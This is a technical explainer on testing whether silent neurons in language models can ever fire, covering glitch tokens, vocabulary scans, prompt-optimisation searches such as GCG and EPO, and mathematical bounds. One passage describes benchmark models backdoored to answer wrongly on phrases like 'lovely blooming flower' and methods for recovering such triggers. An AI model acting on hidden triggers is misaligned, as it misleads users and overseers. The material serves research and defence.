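Neurons that fire at the first position can also matter for the rest of the text. Attention heads often direct much of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) links this pattern to the unusually long vector that the first token has in early layers. It finds that a small set of neurons produces this length, and that setting them to zero shortens the vector. The same neurons lengthen the vectors of a token that the text repeats many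 times. A researcher who ignored position 1 and whose test data had no such repetition could count these neurons as silent, and removing them could then disturb attention throughout the text.

If researchers keep the beginning-of-sequence token in the input but don't record its activations, later tokens still attend to it and the activations at other positions stay the same. Removing the token from the input can change those activations. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that if a model was always trained with this token first, removing it afterwards eliminates the attention sink. Models trained without the token form a slightly weaker sink on whichever token comes first. A count of silent neurons is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states whether the texts included the token and whether the researchers recorded its activations.

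### Glitch tokens

Developers usually build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often use a smaller dataset to build it. Most tokenizers start from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merge pairs that often occur together. If the tokenizer's data contains a string that the model's training data lacks, the vocabulary has an entry that hardly ever appears in training. Merging also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary, such as "TheNitrome" from the username "TheNitromeFan", even when nearly all text uses the longer version.

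Glitch tokens are tokens that make a model behave strangely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, give the example of a question to an OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered sensibly when there was a space before "Nitrome", but when the space was missing, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome" and the model wrote about curry dishes. A typing error can therefore put a very rare token into ordinary text.

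In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined model weights to find tokens that were likely under-trained. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with prompts that should make the model repeat the token, and confirmed a token as under-trained if its output probability stayed below 1%. Of roughly 1,000 tokens tested in each model, they confirmed 49 in GPT-2 Medium, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. All three models use GPT-2's vocabulary, as OPT does, so whether a token is under-trained depends on the model's training data as well as on the tokenizer.

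An under-trained token can make a neuron fire. In models that store input and output vectors separately, the input vector of a token that never appears in training stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero. Even if the token contributes little, layer normalisation still scales the vector that reaches the neuron to its usual length. That vector can point in a direction the neuron never received during training, so nothing in training kept the neuron's pre-activation below zero there.

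Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, measured what happens inside the network. They asked the chat version of Llama-2-7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and classed the 6,425 it got wrong, a fifth of the vocabulary, as glitch tokens.

The number depends heavily on the test. For the same size of Llama 2, Land and Bartolo used a stricter criterion and confirmed only 20 of 639 suspicious tokens. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) found 4,743 among 31,771 tokens with a prompt that already contained the beginning of the answer. Many of the 6,425 may therefore be tokens that the model has learned reasonably well but fails to repeat with the prompt used in that count.

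Zhang and colleagues ran the prompts for all glitch tokens and an equal number of normal tokens. They recorded each neuron's gate value and the second factor, w_up · x, and reduced these values to two dimensions for plotting. The normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while the glitch tokens were widely scattered. For each layer, they also calculated the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. The differences were greatest in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Fan and colleagues later found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, where the gap between glitch and normal tokens was larger in the two feedforward factors than in the attention outputs and grew in deeper layers.

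For their repair method, Zhang and colleagues also looked for neurons that are inactive on normal tokens. They took a random 10% of the normal tokens, about 2,560, and selected the neurons in layers 19 to 28 that met this condition:

activation ≤ 1 for every token in the sample

They describe some of these neurons as abnormally activated by glitch tokens. This is the closest published evidence that a rare token can activate neurons that ordinary tokens leave inactive, but it does not show that silent neurons wake up, for three reasons:

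- The threshold is loose. A SiLU gate has a value of 1 when its pre-activation is about 1.28, so a gate could be well above zero on every normal token and still count as inactive. For the factor w_up · x, which has no activation function, a value of −20 would also count as inactive.
- The sample is small. A neuron that exceeds the threshold on 28 of the roughly 25,600 normal tokens has about a 5% chance of not doing so on any token in the sample.
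- All the prompts were requests to repeat a token, so the neurons may be active in ordinary documents.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the selected neurons respond to glitch tokens. When they reduced the activations of these neurons and raised those of neurons that are nearly always active on normal tokens, the model handled 62.58% of the glitch tokens correctly. Because they changed both groups at once, the result does not show how much the inactive neurons contributed.

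Glitch tokens remain common in newer models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and classed between 11.86% and 19.50% of tokens as glitch tokens. Their test is broad, since a token fails if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters. They did not report activations, so the study does not show which neurons these tokens activate.

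### Scanning the whole vocabulary

Because the vocabulary is a finite list, a researcher can test every token without waiting for rare ones to appear in a corpus. The scan below feeds token IDs directly into the model, so the tokenizer cannot split a rare token into more common ones. It records each neuron's highest pre-activation and the input that produced it.

1. Run every vocabulary entry alone, at position 1.
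2. Run every entry at position 2, after the beginning-of-text token, if the model uses one.
3. Run every entry after ten fixed contexts, such as an English paragraph, a piece of code, a mathematical formula and a chat conversation. Place it at positions 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 2,048.
4. Run every entry as a sequence of 64 copies, because repeated tokens can activate neurons that otherwise fire only at position 1.

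The list should include special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a user's message or the end of an answer. Chat models receive these in every conversation, but a probe dataset of web pages may contain none. The chat context in step 3 should use the model's real chat format.

Fan and colleagues found 224 entries in Llama 2's vocabulary that ordinary typing cannot produce, because the tokenizer always turns their text into other tokens. A neuron that fires only on one of these entries is not dead over all token sequences, but it may be dead over everything a user can type. The researcher should therefore label these entries instead of leaving them out.

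For a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, the cost is as follows.

| Step | Tokens to process |
|---|---|
| 1. Every entry alone | 50,000 |
| 2. Every entry after the beginning-of-text token | 50,000 |
| 3. Every entry in ten contexts at five positions | 2,500,000 |
| 4. Every entry repeated 64 times | 3,200,000 |
| Total | 5,800,000 |

This is less than a third of the 20 million tokens in the OPT measurement. Step 3 takes few tokens only if the researcher processes each context once, stores the result and reuses it for every entry. Otherwise, the model would read the contexts again for each entry, and step 3 alone would take about 1.7 billion tokens. Gemma 4, with 262,144 entries, would need about five times as many tokens as the table shows.

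The scan also takes much less computation than testing how a model responds to each token. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the test generates about twenty tokens for each vocabulary entry, while reading activations takes one run through the model. Their full test of Llama 2's vocabulary took more than ten hours.

Step 1 is exhaustive for position 1. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the 50,000 runs cover the first position of every possible token sequence. If a neuron stays at or below zero in all of them, no text can make it fire there.

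Later positions have no such short list, because attention adds information from earlier tokens. Covering position 2 completely would take 2.5 billion runs, one for each pair of tokens, which might be feasible for a small model. Position 3 would take 125 trillion. If every text begins with the same token, these figures apply one position later.

Suppose a neuron responds to the phrase "New York Times". Ignoring normalisation, the token "Times" might give it a pre-activation of −1.0, and attention might add 0.6 when "New" comes earlier and 0.7 when "York" does. Either word alone leaves the pre-activation below zero, at −0.4 or −0.3, but both together raise it to 0.3, and the neuron fires. Although the scan runs "Times" dozens of times, it would miss this neuron unless one of its ten contexts contained both words.

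A neuron that never fires during the scan may therefore still respond to some combination of tokens. Finding such a combination requires a search that optimises whole token sequences, and a proof that none exists must bound everything attention can add.

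## Searching for an input that makes a silent neuron fire

A scan of the vocabulary can miss a neuron that needs several tokens together, such as the one for "New York Times". Instead of testing a fixed list, a researcher can start from any input, change it so that the neuron's pre-activation rises, and repeat until the neuron fires or the time runs out. This is an optimisation problem over an input set X:

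x* = the input x in X with the highest pre-activation z(x)

The neuron is dead over X exactly when z(x*) is zero or lower. But search methods for text return the best input they found, which may not be x*. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the neuron is dead over X, though a single input in X that makes it fire proves that it isn't.

In a language model where later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, the search only has to check the last position of each text. If a neuron fires on a token in the middle of a text, it also fires at the end of the same text cut off right after that token.

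### Why the search must use the pre-activation

For images, the usual method is gradient ascent, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes for neurons in vision models. The gradient shows how the neuron's value would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The researcher moves all pixels a small step in the direction that raises the value, and then computes the gradient again:

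x ← x + η · ∂z/∂x

Here η is the step size. The process stops at a local maximum, an input that no small change improves, though a very different input may give a higher value.

To search for an input that makes a silent ReLU neuron fire, the researcher has to maximise the pre-activation z rather than the output. The output is zero at every input tried and stays zero after any small change, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the input. The pre-activation can still rise, for example from −5 to −4.9, so its gradient can guide the search.

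With SiLU, a search that maximises the output can push a silent neuron's pre-activation z further below zero, because the output rises from −0.033 at z = −5 to −0.015 at z = −6. The same happens with GELU when z is below about −0.75.

### Why text is harder than images

Tokens can't be changed gradually the way pixels can, so one approach is to optimise the input vectors themselves, without requiring them to match any token. The result is usually far from real text. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), the optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the closest real word, where 1 means the same direction.

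*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) found that optimised vectors activated BERT's neurons at 42.5 on average, while the best real word for each neuron reached only 1.28. An optimised vector can therefore make a neuron fire strongly even when no real word does. Replacing the vector with the nearest word does not solve the problem, because for 99.7% of the neurons a different word activated the neuron most.

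### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches over real tokens and uses the gradient only to suggest which ones to try. Applied to a neuron, it works as follows:

1. Start with a prompt of fixed length, often random tokens.
2. Write the prompt as a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the token present and 0 elsewhere. Compute the gradient of z with respect to every cell.
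3. For each position, list the k tokens with the most promising gradients.
4. Create a batch of candidate prompts, each of which replaces one token with a token from the list for that position.
5. Run the model on every candidate, keep the one with the highest z, and return to step 2.

If g(p, v) is the gradient for token v at position p, the estimated gain from replacing token u with token v is

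gain ≈ g(p, v) − g(p, u)

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimate can be wrong because swapping a token is a large change, and attention and normalisation do not respond to it in proportion. Step 5 corrects the errors. For example, if the prompt is "old York Times" and z is −0.3, the gradient might predict that replacing "old" with "Royal" raises z by 0.9 and replacing it with "New" raises z by 0.5. When the model runs both prompts, "Royal" might lower z to −0.5 while "New" raises it to 0.3, which makes the neuron fire.

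GCG can find an input that makes this neuron fire because each correct word raises the pre-activation on its own. If "New" and "York" added nothing separately and 1.3 together, no single swap would improve z, and the search would have to find the second word by chance.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, since nothing in its objective favours readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, or EPO, which subtracts a penalty for unlikely text:

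L = f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of the tokens in prompt t)

Here f(t) is the value to maximise, such as a neuron's activation. A token's cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the language model assigned to it, so an average of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−4), or about 1.8%. A larger λ gives more fluent prompts and weaker activations. With λ = 0 and a single prompt, EPO is the same as GCG.

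Because the right λ isn't known in advance, EPO keeps eight prompts, each the best so far for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it creates 32 variants of each prompt using GCG's token swaps, then picks the best of all 256 variants for each λ. Every 30 rounds it keeps only one prompt and restarts from it, because the search often gets stuck.

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model, using 12-token prompts and 300 rounds. They looked most closely at neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". For comparison, they took the 64 examples that activated the neuron most from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. EPO's prompts with a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for 12-token pieces of the Pile, activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than any of those examples. Some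 of EPO's prompts contain combinations such as "ie example, if", and others contain misspellings.

These results date from 2024 and come from neurons already known to fire. If a silent neuron's activation rose by as much, one whose highest pre-activation on a corpus was −1 could fire on fairly fluent text. This extrapolates from one neuron, and a unit of activation does not mean the same thing in every model.

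The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs on the same neuron from different random starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who ran EPO only once might have seen a weak response or none.

EPO does not replace scanning text either. Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that push the residual stream in a random direction, using 50 directions in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better.

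A scan tests every neuron at once, while a search has to run separately for each one. One EPO run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. One run for each of the more than 25,800 silent neurons in a single layer of the largest OPT model would take about 60 days at that speed. Without the fluency penalty, the model only has to run up to the neuron's layer, so searches in early layers take much less computation.

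### ContextBench and later methods

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal is to activate a sparse autoencoder latent from Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. In another 500, the goal is to change one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different next word. The remaining ten use models trained to behave differently when a certain phrase or kind of text appears, and the goal is to find that trigger.

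They also added two variants of EPO. One asks GPT-4o to propose new versions of the current prompts every 50 rounds. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second language model rewrite the rest. Both can change several tokens at once, which single swaps cannot do.

On the latent tasks, Graham and colleagues compared prompts whose cross-entropy was between 3 and 9. All three versions of EPO found prompts that activated the latent more strongly than the best examples from a large text collection on about 95% of latents or more, and GCG did so on 69%. The EPO variant that rewrites the less important tokens beat standard EPO on 60% of latents. GPT-4o on its own did much worse, even with a description of the latent and examples of text that activates it, neither of which would exist for a silent neuron.

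The benchmark leaves out latents that fire on fewer than 1 token in 100,000, so it does not test the methods on units that rarely fire. A latent at that limit would fire about 200 times in 20 million tokens.

The trigger tasks are closer to the case of a silent neuron, because the search may never have come across the trigger. Three of the models answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". EPO found the one-token trigger in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither found the two-token or three-token phrase. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the search getting no signal until the whole phrase is in place.

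These searches maximised the probability of certain output tokens, a more distant target than a neuron's pre-activation. For another model in the benchmark, Graham and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal activations to recognise the trigger, then used the detector's direction as the target. This search produced the hidden behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. A pre-activation may be a similarly good target, but the detector was trained on examples of the trigger, and nobody has examples of inputs that make a silent neuron fire.

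*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) addresses the dependence on the starting prompt. The method first builds prompts token by token from words the model considers likely, keeping three groups of prompts that do not compete with one another. It then improves the prompts by swapping tokens, using both gradients and the model's suggestions. On latents from Gemma 2 2B, it consistently did better than GCG, EPO and a search without gradients. Its prompts have ten tokens, so it would still miss a neuron that fires only beyond the thousandth position.

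### Neuron coverage and concolic testing

Software engineers began searching for inputs that activate unused neurons before language models were common. Programmers judge a set of tests partly by the share of a program's code that the tests run. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, carried this idea over to neural networks as neuron coverage:

coverage of T = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one input in T) ÷ (number of neurons)

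With ReLU and a threshold t of zero, the neurons that are not covered are exactly those that are silent on T.

Pei and colleagues often used higher thresholds, such as 0.25 or 0.75, after rescaling each layer's outputs on each input so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. Whether a neuron counts as covered then depends on the other outputs in its layer. If a layer's outputs are 0, 0.001 and 0.002, they become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the neuron with an output of 0.001 counts as covered at a threshold of 0.25. In a layer whose outputs range from 0 to 20, an output of 3 becomes 0.15, so that neuron doesn't count as covered.

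At a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs covered no more than 34% of the neurons in any of the 15 networks tested. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks.

DeepXplore changes existing inputs by gradient ascent, both to activate neurons that are still uncovered and to make similar networks disagree. It reached 100% coverage within about three minutes, but only after Pei and colleagues had excluded the fully connected layers of the image networks, where some neurons were very hard to activate. Those neurons may be dead, or the search may have failed to find inputs that activate them. DeepXplore's formula maximises a neuron's output, and for a ReLU neuron the gradient of that output is zero while the neuron is inactive, so the search has no direction to follow.

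*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the pre-activation instead. The method picks the existing input that brings an uncovered neuron closest to firing, then calculates a new input with linear programming, which solves problems with linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming works here because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron in the earlier layers switches on or off.

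Take a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), z = h₁ + 2h₂ − 1.5

At the input (0.9, 0.3), both h₁ and h₂ are on and z is −0.5. While both are on, z equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 3.5. The program searches for the closest input that keeps both on and makes z positive, and finds x₁ = 1 with x₂ just above 0.5.

The same calculation fails when it starts from the input (0.2, 0.1). There h₁ is on and h₂ is off, so z equals x₁ − x₂ − 1.5, which is never above −0.5. No input with this pattern makes the neuron fire, though inputs with another pattern do. A failed calculation therefore rules out only the pattern of its starting input, and ruling out every pattern takes an exact method such as integer programming.

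On MNIST, the method covered 97.6% of neurons, against 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. Sun and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours, while DeepXplore finished in seconds. When the search for an input exceeds its computation limit, the program records a failure for that neuron, so the remaining 2.4% include any dead neurons and any the search missed. The method does not transfer directly to language models, because attention and layer normalisation are not linear even when no neuron switches on or off, and because text is made of separate tokens.

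### Criticism of neuron coverage

Engineers wanted neuron coverage to show how well they had tested a network, but critics doubt that it does. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that a few inputs are usually enough for high coverage. In *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment that reached 100% coverage with 25 MNIST images after the experimenters gave inactive neurons random values between 0 and 0.1. It is unclear from the description whether these neurons were input pixels or hidden neurons. If they were hidden neurons, overwriting their values would not show whether an image can activate them.

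Unnatural inputs score well on coverage measures. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) compared valid and invalid test inputs across eight networks, three ways of generating tests and four coverage measures. In 72% of cases, the invalid inputs achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones.

High coverage is also a poor indicator of robustness, a network's ability to keep its answer when someone changes the input slightly. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two across 100 image classifiers. The correlation between neuron coverage and one robustness score was between −0.16 and −0.29, which is weak and in the wrong direction. They found no significant correlation between coverage and a second robustness score.

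Defenders of coverage have replied with better measures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) proposes a stricter criterion based on combinations of neurons in neighbouring layers. Under this criterion, ten random inputs achieved only 8.9% coverage, and 550 inputs chosen to increase coverage achieved 31%. The study of invalid inputs recommends generating tests that resemble the training data, and Mani and colleagues measure how well the tests cover the kinds of data the network distinguishes.

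The weak link to robustness does not matter for dead neurons, because the question is only whether an input can make the neuron fire. The finding about invalid inputs matters a lot, because an unnatural input can show that a neuron is able to fire but not that it fires in use. Stricter criteria do not help either. No test can meet a criterion that requires a dead neuron to switch on, so a low score could mean poor tests or dead neurons.

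### Token sequences that no string produces

GCG and EPO swap tokens directly, so they can produce a token sequence that the tokenizer would not produce from any text. Suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens "example", "exam" and "ple", and the tokenizer always turns the word "example" into the single token. The sequence "exam", "ple" then spells an ordinary word, but no typed text produces it. To check a sequence, a researcher converts it to text, tokenizes that text and compares the result with the original sequence. If they differ, no string produces the original sequence, provided that the tokenizer loses no information when it converts text to tokens.

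Thompson and colleagues search over tokens directly and describe no such check. Adding one would take little work, because the search can discard any candidate that fails it. Sequences that fail are still worth recording, since a program can send their token numbers straight to the model. A model can also generate such a sequence itself, because it picks its output one token at a time.

The kind of input that makes a neuron fire determines what the firing proves.

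| Input that makes the neuron fire | What it proves | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A passage from a real document | Not dead over ordinary text | How often it fires |
| A strange token sequence that some string produces | Not dead over what a user can type | Whether ordinary text makes it fire |
| A token sequence that no string produces | Not dead over all token sequences | Whether anything a user types makes it fire |
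| Free input vectors | Not dead over all normalised vectors | Whether any token sequence makes it fire |

A strange prompt that makes a neuron fire is weak evidence that ordinary text would too. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can tell optimised prompts from natural ones using only a few of the model's internal activations. If a gibberish prompt makes the neuron fire, a researcher can then test natural variations of it or use it to choose the altered distribution for importance sampling.

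### Calibrating a failed search

When a search finds nothing, the neuron may be dead, or the search may be too weak. The researcher can measure how weak it is by running it on neurons that are known to fire, but very rarely:

1. Read a large corpus and select neurons in the same layer that fired only a few times.
2. Withhold the texts on which they fired. The search must not start from these texts, and the researcher must not use them to choose its settings.
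3. Run exactly the same search as on the silent neurons, with the same prompt lengths, number of rounds and number of restarts.
4. Report the recovery rate r, the share of these neurons that the search makes fire.

Let q be the probability, before the search, that a silent neuron can fire on some token sequence. If the search would find a firing input for such a neuron with probability r, then after a failure

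P(can fire) = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + 1 − q]

| Recovery rate r | P(can fire) after a failure, if q = 50% | P(can fire) after a failure, if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

At a recovery rate of 5%, about what EPO achieved on the one-token trigger, a failure changes almost nothing.

The recovery rate can also be used to estimate how many neurons the search missed. Suppose a search makes 180 of 1,000 silent neurons fire. If the recovery rate is 90%, about 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 of them can fire, and the search missed about 20. If the rate is 30%, about 600 can fire, and the search missed about 420. If the search recovered 90 of 100 calibration neurons, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 83% to 94%.

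All this assumes that silent neurons are no harder to activate than the calibration neurons, which is doubtful because ordinary text is already known to activate the calibration neurons. Reporting the recovery rate separately for neurons that fired once, ten times and a hundred times would help test the assumption. If the rate is lower for neurons that fired less often, it is probably lower still for silent ones.

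Researchers can also make calibration neurons that fire as rarely as they like. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation reaches 5.0 on one text in the corpus and no more than 4.6 on any other. Subtracting 4.8 from its bias makes it fire only on that text, with an activation of 0.2. Researchers can then test whether the search finds an input that makes it fire.

Nobody appears to have published a search of this kind, calibrated or not, on neurons reported dead in a language model, so the question Voita and colleagues left open, whether OPT's silent neurons can fire at all, remains unanswered. OPT's weights are public, and a first test could use a sample of neurons. Ten EPO runs on each of 1,000 silent neurons and 100 calibration neurons would take about 25 days on one GPU at the speed measured on Pythia-12B, and less without the fluency penalty.

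## Proving that no input can make a neuron fire

A search can only raise the highest pre-activation that anyone has found. A proof that a neuron is dead comes from the other direction, with a number U that the pre-activation cannot exceed:

z(x) ≤ U for every x in X

If U is zero or lower, the neuron is dead over the input set X, and the calculation of U proves this. If U is positive, the neuron may still be dead, because U can be far above the true maximum. The methods below differ mainly in how close U comes to that maximum and how much computation they need.

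### A certificate from the weights alone

Layer normalisation gives the vector x̂ in the formula z = w · x̂ + b a mean of zero and a length of √d. Since the numbers in x̂ add up to zero, subtracting the same amount from every weight changes nothing, so w can be replaced by w₀, the weights minus their mean. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, which gives

largest possible z = √d × ‖w₀‖ + b

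Here ‖w₀‖ is the length of w₀, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the result is zero or lower, the neuron is dead over all normalised vectors, and so over all token sequences.

Subtracting the mean can matter a lot. A neuron whose 768 weights all equal 0.02 has a weight vector of length 0.55, but its weighted sum is zero for every normalised vector, so its pre-activation is always b.

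The test is exact for this input set. If the result is positive, the normalised vector in the direction of w₀ makes the neuron fire. For the toy neuron with weights (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and bias −2, the length of w₀ is about 1.58, so the largest possible z is 2 × 1.58 − 2 = 1.16. The vector (1.26, −1.26, 0.63, −0.63) gives this value.

The test rarely gives a certificate when d is large. Take d = 768, a weight length of 0.5 and a constant of −2:

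√768 × 0.5 − 2 = 27.7 × 0.5 − 2 ≈ 11.9

The neuron gets no certificate, but it would rarely fire on vectors that point in random directions. The weighted sum for such vectors is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the neuron fires only when the sum is more than four standard deviations above its mean, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. With a constant of −4, a random direction would make the neuron fire about 2 times in 10^16, but the largest possible z would still be 9.9. Only a constant of −13.9 or lower would give a certificate. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, where d is 9,216, a certificate requires a constant at least 96 times the length of the weight vector below zero.

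Vectors from real text do not point in random directions, so these frequencies do not predict how often a neuron will fire on text. They show how large the gap is between a neuron that almost no vector activates and one that no vector can activate.

Training can close this gap. A neuron that never fires receives no training signal, but many training recipes use weight decay, which still shrinks its weights slightly at each step and often leaves its bias alone. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, the weights lose 0.001% of their size per step. If nothing else changes, the neuron in the example would reach a weight length of 0.072 after about 194,000 steps, and the test would certify it from then on. Shrinking the weights cannot make the neuron fire along the way, because a weighted sum too small to overcome the negative constant stays too small when it shrinks.

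### Models without a constant term

The test can never succeed in a model that uses RMSNorm and has no biases, such as Llama. The pre-activation in such a model is w · x̂. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the largest possible pre-activation is √d × ‖w‖, which is positive unless every weight is zero.

Reversing the sign of x̂ shows the same thing. If a neuron has a pre-activation of −3 on some normalised vector, it has a pre-activation of +3 on the opposite vector, which is also a possible output of RMSNorm. Half of all random directions make the neuron fire. If a neuron in such a model never fires on text, the earlier layers must be producing no vectors that give it a positive pre-activation. A proof that no input can make it fire therefore has to use limits on what the earlier layers can produce.

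### A tighter bound for the first block

For neurons in the first feedforward block, a researcher can use the fact that the vocabulary is finite. The bound in this subsection is derived from the model's formulas, not from experiments. It applies to models like OPT that normalise the vector before each block.

Before the first block, the residual stream at position p is a vector r(t, p) that depends only on the token t there. Each attention head in the first block then adds a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The vector a_h(t′, p′) that head h takes from token t′ at position p′ depends only on t′ and p′, so a program can calculate all of these vectors in advance.

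A weighted average of numbers is never larger than the largest of them. For any text that has token t at position p, the weighted sum before normalisation is therefore at most

top(t, p) = w₀ · r(t, p) + sum over heads of [largest w₀ · a_h(t′, p′) over all t′ and all p′ ≤ p]

with the constant terms of the attention block added in. Layer normalisation then divides by the standard deviation σ of the vector. Attention can reduce σ, but by no more than the standard deviations of the vectors it adds:

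spread(t, p) = σ(r(t, p)) − sum over heads of [largest σ(a_h(t′, p′)) over all t′ and all p′ ≤ p]

If the result is negative, the researcher uses zero. A neuron with a negative constant b fires only if its weighted sum before normalisation exceeds |b| × σ. It cannot fire on token t at position p if

top(t, p) ≤ |b| × spread(t, p)

If this holds for every token and position, the neuron is dead over all token sequences.

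Suppose b = −2 and the model has 12 heads, each of which can add at most 0.05 to the weighted sum and reduce σ by at most 0.03. For one token, w₀ · r is 0.3 and σ is 1.0, so top is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, spread is 1.0 − 0.36 = 0.64, and |b| × spread is 1.28. Because 0.9 is less than 1.28, the neuron cannot fire on this token, whatever text comes before it. For another token with the same σ, w₀ · r is 0.8, so top is 1.4. This is above 1.28, so the bound does not settle whether the neuron can fire on that token.

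Even an incomplete proof can narrow the search for an input that makes the neuron fire. If the bound rules out all but 40 tokens, the neuron can fire only when the current token is one of those 40. The calculation also gives the earlier token that would contribute most to firing through each head, and these tokens make a natural starting prompt.

The bound assumes that every head puts all its attention on its own best token. A text can bring a single head close to this by repeating that token many times, but 12 heads may need 12 different tokens. The bound also combines the largest weighted sum with the smallest spread, and there may be no text that produces both.

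The 66-billion-parameter OPT model has about 100 million combinations of token and position. Testing them all on the 36,864 neurons in its first block takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, or on the order of an hour on one graphics processor.

The calculation is simpler for models like Llama, which encode position inside the attention weights, so the vectors r and a_h depend only on the token. RMSNorm divides by a positive number, which cannot change the sign of the pre-activation, and the pre-activation has no constant term. The researcher therefore only has to check whether top(t) is zero or lower for every token t. In these models the bound could certify first-block neurons that the test on the weights alone never can.

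The method fails in the second block because the vector that a head takes from an earlier position already depends on all the text before that position, which leaves too many possible vectors to enumerate.

### Passing bounds through the layers

For later layers, researchers calculate a range for every unit in one layer and use those ranges to calculate the next layer's. The simplest method is interval propagation. If each input to a neuron lies between a lower and an upper limit, researchers find the neuron's largest possible pre-activation by setting inputs with positive weights to their upper limits and inputs with negative weights to their lower limits.

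The small network used earlier to explain concolic testing shows the weakness of this. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), z = h₁ + 2h₂ + c

Each of h₁ and h₂ can reach 1, so interval propagation gives z ≤ 3 + c. But h₁ reaches 1 only at the input (1, 0) and h₂ only at (1, 1), so they can't both be 1 at once, and the true maximum of z is 2 + c. The interval bound is too high because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

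Linear bound propagation keeps that connection. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. For a pre-activation a between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the line is

ReLU(a) ≤ u × (a − l) / (u − l)

In the example, both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. Substituting these gives z ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 + c, which is at most 2.5 + c.

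| Constant c | Interval bound | Linear bound | True maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | The neuron can fire |
| −2.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Dead, but neither bound proves it |
| −2.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | Dead, and the linear bound proves it |
| −3.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | Dead, and both bounds prove it |

Both kinds of bound get looser with depth. Suppose every neuron has 768 inputs and random weights of typical size 1/√768. Ordinary signals then stay about the same size from layer to layer, but interval propagation adds up the absolute values of the weights, which total about 0.8 × √768 ≈ 22. Each layer therefore widens the ranges about 22 times, ignoring what the ReLUs cut off, and after three layers they are more than 10,000 times as wide.

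Linear bounds grow more slowly because positive and negative contributions of the same input can cancel. But every ReLU that could be either on or off adds error. The straight line that bounds the ReLU from above is furthest from it at a = 0, where the gap is 0.5 for a range of −1 to 1 and 5 for a range of −10 to 10. Wider ranges in one layer therefore cause larger errors in the next and leave more ReLUs that could be either on or off.

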